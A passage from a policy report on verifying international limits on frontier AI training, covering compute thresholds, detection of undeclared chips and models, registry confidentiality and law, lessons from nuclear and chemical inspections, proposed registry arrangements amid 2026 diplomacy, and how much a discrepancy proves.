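|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7,900 | 11 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 790 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 79 | 110 kilowatts |

A site that draws 11 megawatts uses about as much electricity as 9,000 American homes. It needs substantial cooling and a large power connection, which satellite images or utility records might reveal. A site that draws 110 kilowatts could fit in a small part of an ordinary commercial building, and its power use would not stand out. Searching for data centres might therefore help to enforce a limit of 10²⁶, but it would do little to enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴.

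Even a large site may be hard to identify from outside. Harack and colleagues expect satellite images and other independent intelligence to show only the broad pattern of a state's investment in computing and power. An unexplained industrial building may have nothing to do with AI. When the IAEA visited two suspected waste sites in North Korea in September 1992, it found that one had no connection with nuclear work.

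Baker and colleagues distinguish hidden sites from undeclared chips inside a known data centre. Satellite images would be little help in finding undeclared chips, because the building and its power supply already have an accepted purpose. Inspectors would have to check the rooms and count the equipment. The secret buildings at Iraq's research centre show why access to a declared site should include the parts that the state has not declared.

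Inspectors may have to visit small data centres too. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many sites with little loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 5,000-chip cluster that might join others in a large run. Ten such clusters would have the same capacity as the 50,000 chips in the accounting example.

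### Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence

People who know about an undeclared model can report it even when the chip records are incomplete. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence could each help check every part of an agreement. A whistleblower programme could protect secrets by keeping its scope narrow and taking reports in private.

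How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about an unregistered model and how loyal they are. If 200 people knew about a forbidden training run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With 20 people, it would be about 18%. But employees do not decide independently, and fear of punishment could silence a whole group at once. Scher and Thiergart are more confident than Baker and colleagues that whistleblower programmes and interviews would work.

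Interviews are more useful when inspectors choose whom to question. Until August 1995, Iraq tended to offer the IAEA only a spokesperson on each technical subject, but afterwards inspectors could question all the relevant staff. At an AI company, an inspector could ask engineers, electricians and data centre technicians separately about the same month, then compare their answers with the registry and the power records. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detectors might eventually help, but warn that governments could abuse them.

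National intelligence can lead inspectors to an undeclared site, as American satellite images did in North Korea. But the suspected state may call the evidence biased, especially if the source stays secret. The false alarms in Iraq are a reason to use such evidence to justify a visit, and to wait for the results before concluding that a state has cheated.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
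|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | Chips missing from the register | Resale, smuggling and old stock |
| Power measurements | Chips busy when the log shows them idle | Different kinds of work can draw similar power |
| Network measurements | Traffic that does not fit the declared work | They need special devices and a secure place for analysis |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and power connections | They do not show what the chips are doing |
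| Whistleblowers | Undeclared sites, runs or models | Few people may know, and they may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other or the records | Some staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Places and purchases that no declaration mentions | Other states may be unable to check it |

### What would remain undetected

Baker and colleagues' framework covers only work that uses thousands of chips. Below that scale, a violation could be smaller than the errors in the power measurements, and perhaps only a few people would know about it. They add that agreements could begin with a much higher threshold, perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, because frontier development was already approaching that scale in early 2025. Inspectors would then have fewer sites to cover, but more work would go unchecked.

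Some unregistered models could remain below that level, because fine-tuning a model or training a specialised one may need little computing power. Training spread over many small clusters might escape notice at each one. A state could also rent chips in a country outside the agreement, where inspectors would have no right to see the records.

Unregistered copies of existing models are even harder to find, because making one requires no training. If a state ran such a copy for a small group of users, compute accounting would probably not reveal it. Baker and colleagues think secure chips and network taps might eventually cover even small uses of a frontier model, but only on hardware that inspectors already know about.

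More efficient training will also bring more capable models below any fixed limit, and better chips will let smaller sites train them. Baker and colleagues would use verification to watch the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before smaller developers could build equally capable models. They do not expect verification to indefinitely prevent a particular capability from spreading.

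## Privacy and commercial secrecy

Much of the evidence that could expose an undeclared model would also be useful to thieves. Network recordings can contain a developer's algorithms, records of what a model did can include customers' private conversations, and a list of data centres could help attackers choose targets. Developers and governments will want to know who can see each part of a registry before they fill it in, but foreign inspectors need to see enough to catch a false entry.

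### Who could misuse each field

The people who would gain from a leak, and the damage they could do, depend on what leaks.

| Information | Who could exploit it | Likely harm | How long it stays sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training methods and data sources | Competitors | They copy a model without paying for the research | Until the methods become common knowledge |
| Cluster addresses and security measures | Thieves and saboteurs | They learn where to attack and what protections to expect | As long as the site is in use |
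| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Criminals and terrorists | They learn which model could help them and how to get past its safeguards | As long as they can get access to the model |
| Size and purpose of state projects | Rival governments | They estimate a state's military or intelligence capabilities | Probably years |
| Records about individuals | Blackmailers, hostile intelligence services, vengeful employers | They threaten, recruit or punish people | Often for life |

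McKernon and colleagues also warn that a leak could endanger everyone, because a developer that learns from it how far ahead its competitors are might neglect safety to catch up.

Entries can also reveal more together than separately. A thief with the whole registry could look for the developer that combines a very capable model with weak security, a comparison that no single company's files would allow.

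Fear of leaks could also make the entries worse. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to be extremely protective of new designs, and point out that regulators would struggle to tell whether a description was specific enough. A developer that distrusted the registry could therefore submit a true but vague description.

### The record of government databases

Opponents of a registry can point to a long history of governments losing sensitive data. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed two break-ins. One exposed the personnel data of 4.2 million people and the other the background investigations of 21.5 million, according to the Office of Rep. Wittman's *OPM Data Breach FAQs* (2015). Because some people were in both groups, the 25.7 million records belonged to 22.1 million people, as IAPP's *21.5 Million Breached in Second OPM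 Hack* explains.

McKernon and colleagues cite this theft as an objection to their own proposal, and attribute it to a hacking group based in China. An AI registry would attract similar hackers, and the hackers' government might be a party to the agreement.

They also name databases that suggest governments can keep dangerous information safe. One belonged to a US programme that collected security plans from chemical plants. In January 2024, an intruder broke into a device connected to that database and returned several times over two days. The *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that ran the programme, lists what the intruder might have reached, including the quantities of chemicals at each site, the location of security features, the types of fence and alarm, and personal details of staff whom the government had checked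 for links to terrorism.

CISA found no evidence that the intruder took any data or got beyond the first device. The agency had encrypted all the records, and the intruder did not have access to the keys. The case therefore supports both sides, because a determined attacker got into the system but good design appears to have prevented a disaster.

An international registry would be harder to protect if several governments kept copies. If each copy had a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year, a single copy would have a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of a breach within ten years. With three copies and independent risks, the chance of at least one breach would be 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%.

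### Collecting less and dividing access

McKernon and colleagues would keep designs detailed enough to copy out of the registry, partly because they could then not be stolen from it. They also want governments to adopt a standard scale for rating AI security, and mention one that RAND has designed for model weights. A registry entry could then give a rating instead of describing the security measures. The rating would be less useful to a thief than a description, but also less useful to an inspector who wanted to know what to look for on site.

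Rounding the figures has a similar drawback. If a state reported only that each of its five models took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP to train, competitors would learn little about any one model. But the total could be anything from 2.5 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range wide enough to hide two undeclared runs of 10²⁶ each.

Collecting less data can also make it harder to help the victims of a leak. CISA had no authority to collect contact details for the people it had vetted, so after the break-in it had to ask chemical companies to warn them. Some of the vetting records dated from 2015, so deleting records sooner would have left fewer people to warn.

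Governments can also give each group of people only the information it needs. McKernon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration publishes which drugs it has approved but keeps clinical trial data confidential. The EU's chemicals register publishes safety classifications but withholds full compositions and manufacturing processes. Hadfield compares a model registry to the tax system, in which officials see a company's commercial details without making them public. The comparison is weaker for an international agreement, because a foreign government may own or support the company's competitors.

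The most sensitive material can stay with its owner. Inspectors would examine it on site, or send a query to run on a computer there, and take away only the result. This avoids a central store of secrets, but inspectors depend on the owner to preserve the material and give them access.

### Named staff and whistleblowers

A registry needs an emergency contact for each developer, but this can be a job title with a telephone number that someone always answers. Listing everyone who can access a model's weights would be much riskier. McKernon and colleagues warn that these people could become targets if their identities leaked. But they suggest that governments might record who has access to models that could help people make weapons of mass destruction, as the United States does for people who handle dangerous pathogens.

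A developer could keep this list itself and show it to inspectors on site. Inspectors could still choose whom to interview, but they would have to trust that the list was complete or check it against public sources, such as research papers and social media.

Whistleblowers need stronger protection because their own government may be the violator. Baker and colleagues assume that a state might film its employees or tamper with their computers, which would defeat the usual tools for private communication. They propose private meetings in an office that the verifier has secured. If only whistleblowers went there, the visits would identify them, so the company would regularly send all the relevant employees for visits of equal length.

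At the office, employees could read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. Neither the employer's representative nor the verifier's would see the screen. The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees may disclose, which would exclude digital copies of models, data or code. Employees could also tell their company if the foreign officials pressed them for trade secrets.

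The details in a whistleblower's report may still identify them. If only four people knew about a hidden cluster, a sudden inspection there would leave the state with four suspects. Inspectors could visit several other sites first, but this would give the state time to move the chips. Baker and colleagues mention asylum as one possible incentive for whistleblowers, and it would also protect those identified by their government.

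The visits would be practical for an AI developer, whose large projects tend to involve hundreds of people, but much harder to arrange for suppliers such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

### People in training data and user logs

Most people whose information could pass through a verification system have no connection with an AI company. Their medical records, photographs or messages may be in the training data, or they may have typed something private into a chatbot. A registry entry that lists only types of data reveals none of this. Checking the entry creates the danger, because inspectors can repeat a training step only if the developer has kept the data used in that step.

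Baker and colleagues warn that storing such data creates a risk of leaks and may conflict with data protection rules. In Europe, people have a right, with exceptions, to have data about them erased. If a developer erased a patient's record from a training file, nobody could exactly repeat the training steps that used it. A dishonest developer could claim to have erased a record to hide a training step it had misreported. An agreement could limit the share of a training run that erasures may make unrepeatable, but this limit might conflict with patients' rights.

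User logs raise a similar problem. Inspectors may want to re-run real answers to confirm that customers are getting the registered model, but some AI companies let customers choose to have no data stored. The sample can be small, however. As with false training steps, checking about 300 random answers would probably catch a substitution that affected 1% of all answers.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier choose the sample from hashes of the data, before seeing any text. The company would keep the chosen records and could delete the rest. They describe several other ways to protect users:

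- Large customers could keep their own logs and produce them on request.
- Small customers could simply state that their use followed the rules.
- The company could delete logs within days if no discrepancy appeared.
- Encrypted logs could stay in the customer's own country.

Keeping logs in the customer's country matters because moving them may be illegal. McKernon and colleagues cite Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023 for breaking European rules on data transfers.

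Each protection also makes inspections less effective. A company could give a small customer answers from a somewhat smaller model, which the customer might not notice, and use the computing it saved for undeclared work. If a company deletes its logs within a week, inspectors cannot use the logs from March to check what a whistleblower tells them in June.

### What the law protects

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, that they obtain while applying the Act. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. The deletion rule protects developers, but it could destroy records that treaty inspectors would want years later.

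The same article allows the European Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, provided that an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. European officials could therefore share some registry entries with a treaty partner, but only after negotiating such an agreement. A foreign arms inspector might not count as a regulator.

In the United States, anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that commercial information is confidential if a company keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The company does not have to prove that publication would cause it substantial competitive harm. The Trade Secrets Act makes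 it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority.

These rules restrain honest officials and give companies a remedy against careless ones, but they do nothing to stop a foreign intelligence service. Congress could authorise disclosures that the Trade Secrets Act would otherwise forbid, so the act would not prevent a later treaty from opening the registry to foreign inspectors.

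In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto challenged a 1978 US law that let officials publish some of the health and safety data that companies submitted to register pesticides, and use it when considering competitors' applications. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the Constitution may require the government to pay compensation if it discloses them.

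The result depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data companies marked as trade secrets, so disclosing those data could amount to taking property. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the 1978 law took effect, because by then it knew how the government might use them. Even where the government had taken property, Monsanto was entitled only to compensation and could not block the disclosure.

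The case is a reason to settle foreign access when a model registry is set up. If a law promises that only domestic officials will ever see the entries, and the country later shares them under a new treaty, developers could claim compensation for the older entries. If the original law names the fields that foreign inspectors may see, developers will find it much harder to argue that they expected secrecy.

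### xAI's challenge in California

A current lawsuit tests how far these protections extend to AI. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) lists what the summary covers, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, and when the developer collected them. The law does not require developers to publish weights or source code.

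Elon Musk's company xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that its datasets are trade secrets and "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argued that the law compels it to speak and is too vague.

On 5 March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, a law firm's analysis, stresses that he did not rule the law constitutional. He found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he considered xAI's property claim too abstract. To succeed, xAI had to show that the information it would have to publish qualified as a trade secret.

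xAI appealed. At a hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of its case and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, as Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

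Hattingh, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that two other developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have already published their summaries. This weakens the claim that no company could comply without ruining itself, though their summaries may reveal less than xAI fears it would have to disclose.

A confidential registry should be easier to defend than California's law, because a secret that only officials see can keep most of its commercial value. A government might still be able to require confidential entries even if xAI wins its case. A ruling against xAI would not settle whether the government could share the same information with a rival state, which might harm a developer more than a general summary on a website.

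Some campaigners think secrecy already goes too far. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that the public needs more information about how companies build these systems. CAIDP, which also supports the law, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against the use of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has done this if the data are secret. Hadfield treats public transparency as a separate goal, which governments can pursue through other laws while the registry stays confidential.

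### How chemical and nuclear inspectors handle secrets

Chemical companies have let foreign inspectors into their plants since the late 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention's Confidentiality Annex binds the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections. The OPCW must request only the information it needs, classify it by sensitivity, and show it only to staff whose work requires it. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Where possible, the OPCW stores information in a form that does not directly identify the plant.

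If an employee leaks a secret, the OPCW's director-general can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their immunity from prosecution. But under the annex, the organisation is not liable for the leak. A company that lost a valuable formula would have to pursue the individual, who could not repay the loss. AI developers would probably want a compensation fund, because their secrets may be worth billions of dollars.

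The convention also describes how a state can protect secrets when another member demands an inspection of a suspicious site. The hosts may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. They may let inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. They may also limit the analysis of samples to checking for particular banned chemicals or their traces, so that the laboratory learns nothing about the plant's legitimate products. If the hosts restrict access, they must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern in another way.

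Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention receive each other's declarations, but under the IAEA's standard inspection agreement, the agency may not pass what it learns to any government, apart from limited reports to its own board. A model registry that followed the IAEA's rules would expose fewer secrets to rivals, but each government would have to accept the inspectors' conclusions without seeing most of the evidence.

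The nuclear agreement also lets a state keep the design documents for a plant on its premises if it considers the design especially sensitive. Inspectors can study the documents there, and the state must keep them available for later visits. This arrangement would suit AI, because a developer could treat its training code in the same way.

Baker and colleagues borrow two further practices from the IAEA. Inspectors could read the logs of their measuring devices on site, under the owner's supervision, so that the devices never transmit anything outside. The owner could also open a random sample of the devices to check that they contain no hidden functions.

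### Yes-or-no answers

Inspectors cannot be allowed to see the measurements that would identify a nuclear warhead, because a detailed record of the gamma rays and neutrons from its plutonium could reveal how it is built. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a solution called an information barrier. A detector and a computer sit inside a sealed enclosure, and the computer compares the measurements with agreed limits. It might test whether the object contains plutonium, whether the mix of isotopes is suitable for weapons, and whether the amount of plutonium exceeds a threshold. The inspector sees only a green or red light for each test.

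Both the hosts and the inspectors have to trust the box. The hosts fear that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors fear that it will show a green light whatever it measures. The two sides can build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose one for the measurement and another to take apart. They can also test the chosen box on an object that should produce a red light. But once a box has measured a real warhead, the hosts will not let it leave, so the inspectors cannot examine it afterwards. The three parties finished their work without using the system under a treaty.

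A registry could use the same approach by storing each model's exact training compute in a sealed computer, which would show foreign inspectors only whether the figure exceeded the agreed ceiling. The computer could also add up the exact figures for all of a state's models and show whether the total was consistent with the chips the state is known to have. This would avoid the large gap that rounded figures leave.

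An agreement should fix both the questions that inspectors may ask and the number of times they may ask them, because inspectors who were free to invent new questions could work out a secret figure. Suppose they know that a model took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP to train. They could ask whether the figure was above 10²⁶, then whether it was above the midpoint of the remaining range of exponents, and so on, halving that range each time. After seven answers, the highest and lowest possible figures would differ by a factor of only 10^(2/128) ≈ 1.04, so the inspectors would know the figure to within about 4%.

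Yes-or-no answers also hide how close a developer came to the limit. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and one trained with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would both comply with a ceiling of 10²⁶. An inspector who knew the figures would examine the second much more closely, because a small error in its records could conceal a violation. The computer could flag any figure above 90% of the ceiling, which would reveal a little more about the developer but help inspectors choose where to look.

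### Access to five fields

The table shows one way to divide access under an agreement that limits training compute and requires tests before deployment. In the table, a "challenge" is a formal demand to see sealed information.

| Field | Public | Home regulator | Foreign verifier | Sealed until a challenge | What the restriction costs in verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model name, developer and registration status | Everything, except for secret state projects | Everything | Everything, including a code for each secret project | The names behind the codes | Journalists, customers and researchers cannot notice errors about secret projects |
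| Training compute | Nothing at first; exact figures after several years | Exact figure | Whether it is below the ceiling, and whether it is above 90% of it | Exact figure | Inspectors cannot do their own accounting and must trust the sealed computer |
| Cluster addresses | Nothing | Full list | A code for each cluster, and the addresses of those chosen for inspection | The other addresses | Inspectors cannot compare the whole list with satellite images |
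| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Whether the developer ran the agreed tests | Full results | Which tests the model took, and whether it passed | Questions, answers and methods of defeating safeguards | Inspectors may not notice that the testers made little effort |
| Training data, code and saved snapshots | Nothing | A cryptographic commitment to the record | The commitment, and the results of repeating a few random steps in a secured facility | The record itself, which stays with the developer | Inspectors may miss rare false steps, and the developer could destroy the record |

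Instead of disclosing the addresses of its computing clusters, a state could deposit a cryptographic commitment to each address on the day it files the list. If satellite images later showed an unexplained building, the verifier could ask whether it was on the list. To prove that it was, the state would have to open the matching commitment, and it could not add one after the question arrived. The other addresses would stay secret. The verifier would still have to find the building first, and the state would learn from each question which buildings had attracted attention.

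Test results are harder to share safely, because showing the verifier every prompt would help a rival government defeat the model's safeguards. As a compromise, a few examiners from both sides could read the full results in a secure room and report only whether the testers had followed the agreed method.

Sealed records can be opened in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest that a test could first give the verifier more detailed results than usual. Next, the developer's own employees could read the declarations, starting with those who know the work best. Foreign inspectors would read the code only at the end, and whatever they saw would no longer be confidential.

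A limit on challenges would protect developers from speculative searches, but it would also make cheating harder to detect. If a state had registered ten models and a verifier could open two complete training records a year, chosen at random, a particular false record would have a one-in-five chance of being opened that year. Evidence from a whistleblower or a power meter would improve the odds by letting the verifier open the suspicious record first.

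## Who would hold the registry and what would follow a discrepancy

Rules for sealed records depend on who keeps the records and who can order them opened. Governments could run separate national registries and accept each other's entries. The United States and China could exchange data directly. A group of states could run one repository together, or an international agency could hold the entries and send inspectors.

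| Arrangement | Who enters data | Who sees it | Who can demand an inspection | If a member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National registries that recognise each other's entries | Developers, in their home country | The home regulator; partners see the fields it has agreed to share | The home regulator; a partner can only ask, or stop recognising the entries | Partners reject its entries, and its developers have to register abroad |
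| US–China exchange | Each government, for its companies and its own laboratories | The other government | Either government, up to an agreed number a year | The exchange ends, and each side keeps what it has received |
| Joint repository | Developers or governments, in a common format | All members, and the public for harmless fields | A committee of members, if they give it that power | Old entries stay, but new ones stop |
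| International agency | Governments, with supporting records from developers | Inspectors; other members see mainly their conclusions | The agency, or a member through the agency | The agency keeps its files but loses access to the country |

No government has set up any of these to verify limits on frontier models, but in the autumn of 2026 politicians and companies made several promises that could lead towards one or another of them.

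### National registries and the White House Accord

Mutual recognition would require the least of governments, because each would keep its own law. A company that had registered at home could sell in partner countries without filing again. Mutual recognition would be compatible with the view of Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, who said in November that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

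Each country would also depend on the other's regulator. If French officials doubted an American entry, they would have to ask American officials to investigate, and could reject the entry only if the Americans refused. Rejection would hurt a company that wanted French customers, but would not affect a secret government project.

The US federal government currently has little that a partner could recognise. At the end of September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI). Kumari's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of control: a company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator checks both, and a committee of the company's board receives the findings.

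The accord is voluntary. It specifies no common auditor or testing method, so a foreign regulator could not assume that two companies' audits were comparable. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. If Congress did so, and required auditors to use one method and report to a federal office, other countries would have a single auditing system to accept or reject.

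### The talks between Washington and Beijing

An exchange between the United States and China could cover most of the world's frontier computing. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to a UN scientific panel's report summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The two governments would still need rules for computing power that their companies rent in other countries.

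The United States and China have moved quickly but given little detail. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they had held a first AI dialogue by 24 September. That day, Trump said he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Within two days, the two governments had announced further talks and a channel for reporting incidents.

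ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the American and Chinese announcements side by side. They match closely, except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. A registry would need a single definition of what it covered. Trump had given officials 60 days from 29 September to propose a federal definition of super intelligence, but a treaty would need a definition that China also accepted.

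On 19 November, Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington, Trump announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would contain or give a date.

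The most specific result concerns armed forces. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, writes that neither government has explained how it will work in practice. Without an agreed text, a verifier cannot check whether a state's conduct matches what it promised.

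The incident channel comes closest to an exchange of data. A government would use it after something had gone wrong, whereas a registry would supply information routinely. An official who received an alert about a model could use the registry to look up who made it and which tests it had passed.

Other disputes could end such an exchange. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. Because the arrangement would have only two members, either could stop it by withholding its data, as happened with New START.

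### The Paris call and its repository

On 9 November, President Macron of France brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of model evaluations in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They will also study a mechanism for international cooperation, and governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers.

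According to Global News, the common format is meant to let readers compare models, which is hard while each developer chooses its own tests. But a verifier could not learn from evaluation results how much computing went into a model, and a public repository could include only what was safe to publish.

The repository also has no inspectors. The French communiqué sets neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow up.

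BetaKit lists the signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway, the Netherlands and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Global News also counts Japan as a supporter. Britain, Sierra Leone and Bessent took part in the meeting, but their governments are not on BetaKit's list. China, Google and Meta have not signed. Google and Meta had accepted outside audits under the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so their absence from the Paris call does not show that they reject independent evaluation.

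### A UN-linked agency

The proposal closest to an international agency was "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published on 21 September with the endorsement of 22 leaders. They asked UN members to consider creating a body that would write common standards, make verification possible, and convene governments whenever an AI system passed certain capability thresholds. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that the statement creates no agency and defines no thresholds.

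An international agency holding the registry could serve small countries that cannot afford their own inspectors, and rivals could accept its conclusions without seeing each other's secrets. But governments have not agreed on where to put such an agency. All 193 UN members met in Geneva in July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and will meet again in New York in May 2027. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

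China is promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. In July, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. If one group of states registered its models with a UN agency and another with the Shanghai organization, neither institution could calculate the combined computing power of both superpowers.

An agency would also have to offer its members more than inspections. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The September call includes access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation for countries in every region, which could give a state with no frontier developers a reason to join.

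### Sovereignty and concentrated power

The United States, China, Britain and France are missing from the September call, and Hindustan Times reports no reasons for their absence. Trump has declared more generally that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. In September he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported.

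Britain's position may be easier to satisfy. In February 2025 it refused to sign a Paris declaration that China and France signed. NBC Los Angeles' *U.S. and Britain snub international AI accord in Paris* quotes a British spokesperson's complaint that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. A detailed verification agreement could address both objections. Britain now plans to make AI a priority of its G20 presidency in 2027.

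The United States gave no clear reason for refusing the same declaration, but at the summit Vice-President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also said that partnering with "authoritarian regimes" would let them seize a nation's information infrastructure, according to TRT World's *US puts Europe, China on notice over excessive AI regulation*. Anyone who shares that fear would be reluctant to give China a list of American data centres.

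Another argument from sovereignty is that governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and do not want to be stuck with a limit they no longer believe in. Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that members become more likely to violate an agreement if it leaves them too little freedom.

But Finke also argues that governments accepted nuclear inspections, an unprecedented level of outside control, because they thought nuclear war would be worse. A state that came to fear AI as much might accept similar inspections. Trump's offer of joint guardrails with Xi also suggests that he may object less to mutual restraint than to a global body administering it.

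Critics of an agency can also object to its power. Its staff might know every developer's test results and computing capacity, and have the authority to suspend models. A government that gained control of the agency could use this knowledge against its rivals. Finke raises a related concern about a single global project to develop AI, which could become powerful compared with any one member state. If the agreement could end only once a particular country had joined the project, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out.

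An inspection agency would not have to build models or hold their weights, and tiered access would keep the most sensitive records with their owners. Members could also limit inspectors to reporting what they find and leave the response, including any punishment, to governments. The UN's scientific panel similarly declined to make policy recommendations because it thought they would politicise its evidence.

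The other arrangements concentrate power too. A national registry gives one government leverage over its companies and their foreign customers. A US–China exchange would leave all other countries dependent on what the two governments report, although the risks would affect them too. Several participants in Tanner and colleagues' discussion valued the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence how the world governs AI.

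### How much a discrepancy proves

Whoever holds the registry will find entries that do not match other evidence, and most of these discrepancies may be innocent even if the checks are good. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of parties cheat, and that a review finds a discrepancy for 90% of the cheats and 10% of the honest parties. About two-thirds of the parties with discrepancies would then be honest.

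In 1,000 reviews, 50 would concern cheats and 950 would concern honest parties. The cheats would produce 0.90 × 50 = 45 discrepancies and the honest parties 0.10 × 950 = 95. The chance that a discrepancy means cheating is therefore:

45 ÷ (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

If members punished every party with a discrepancy, about two-thirds of those they punished would be innocent. The check catches nine cheats in ten, but there are 19 honest parties for every cheat, so even a modest false-alarm rate flags more honest parties than cheats.

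The chance that a discrepancy means cheating also depends on how common cheating is. It would be about 8% if 1% of parties cheated, and about 69% if 20% did. Rivals will disagree about how common cheating is. American officials who think China likely to cheat could see a mismatch as near proof, while Chinese officials, who know their own records are untidy, could see the same mismatch as a clerical error. They are more likely to settle the matter if they agree on a procedure before either accuses the other.

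Clarification adds evidence about who is cheating. Suppose that 80% of the honest parties can explain their discrepancy and 20% of the cheats can invent an explanation that is accepted. That leaves 19 honest parties and 36 cheats, so the chance that an unexplained discrepancy reflects cheating rises to about 65%. If an inspection then finds apparent proof of a violation in 70% of the remaining cheats but only 2% of the remaining honest parties, the chance that such a finding is right is about 98%.

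This caution lets some cheats escape. Members would catch only about half of the original 50, because five never produced a discrepancy, nine explained theirs away and about 11 passed the inspection. Better inspections would catch more, as would reopening old cases when new evidence appeared. The calculation assumes that each step produces new evidence. If inspectors only read the records that the state had already used in its explanation, they would learn little more.

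A missing entry is often even weaker evidence of secret training than a mismatched one. Members of the Paris Agreement had to submit national plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by that September, according to Finke. If members of an AI registry were similarly late, treating every late filing as a sign of secret training would mean suspecting most of them.

### From a query to a suspension

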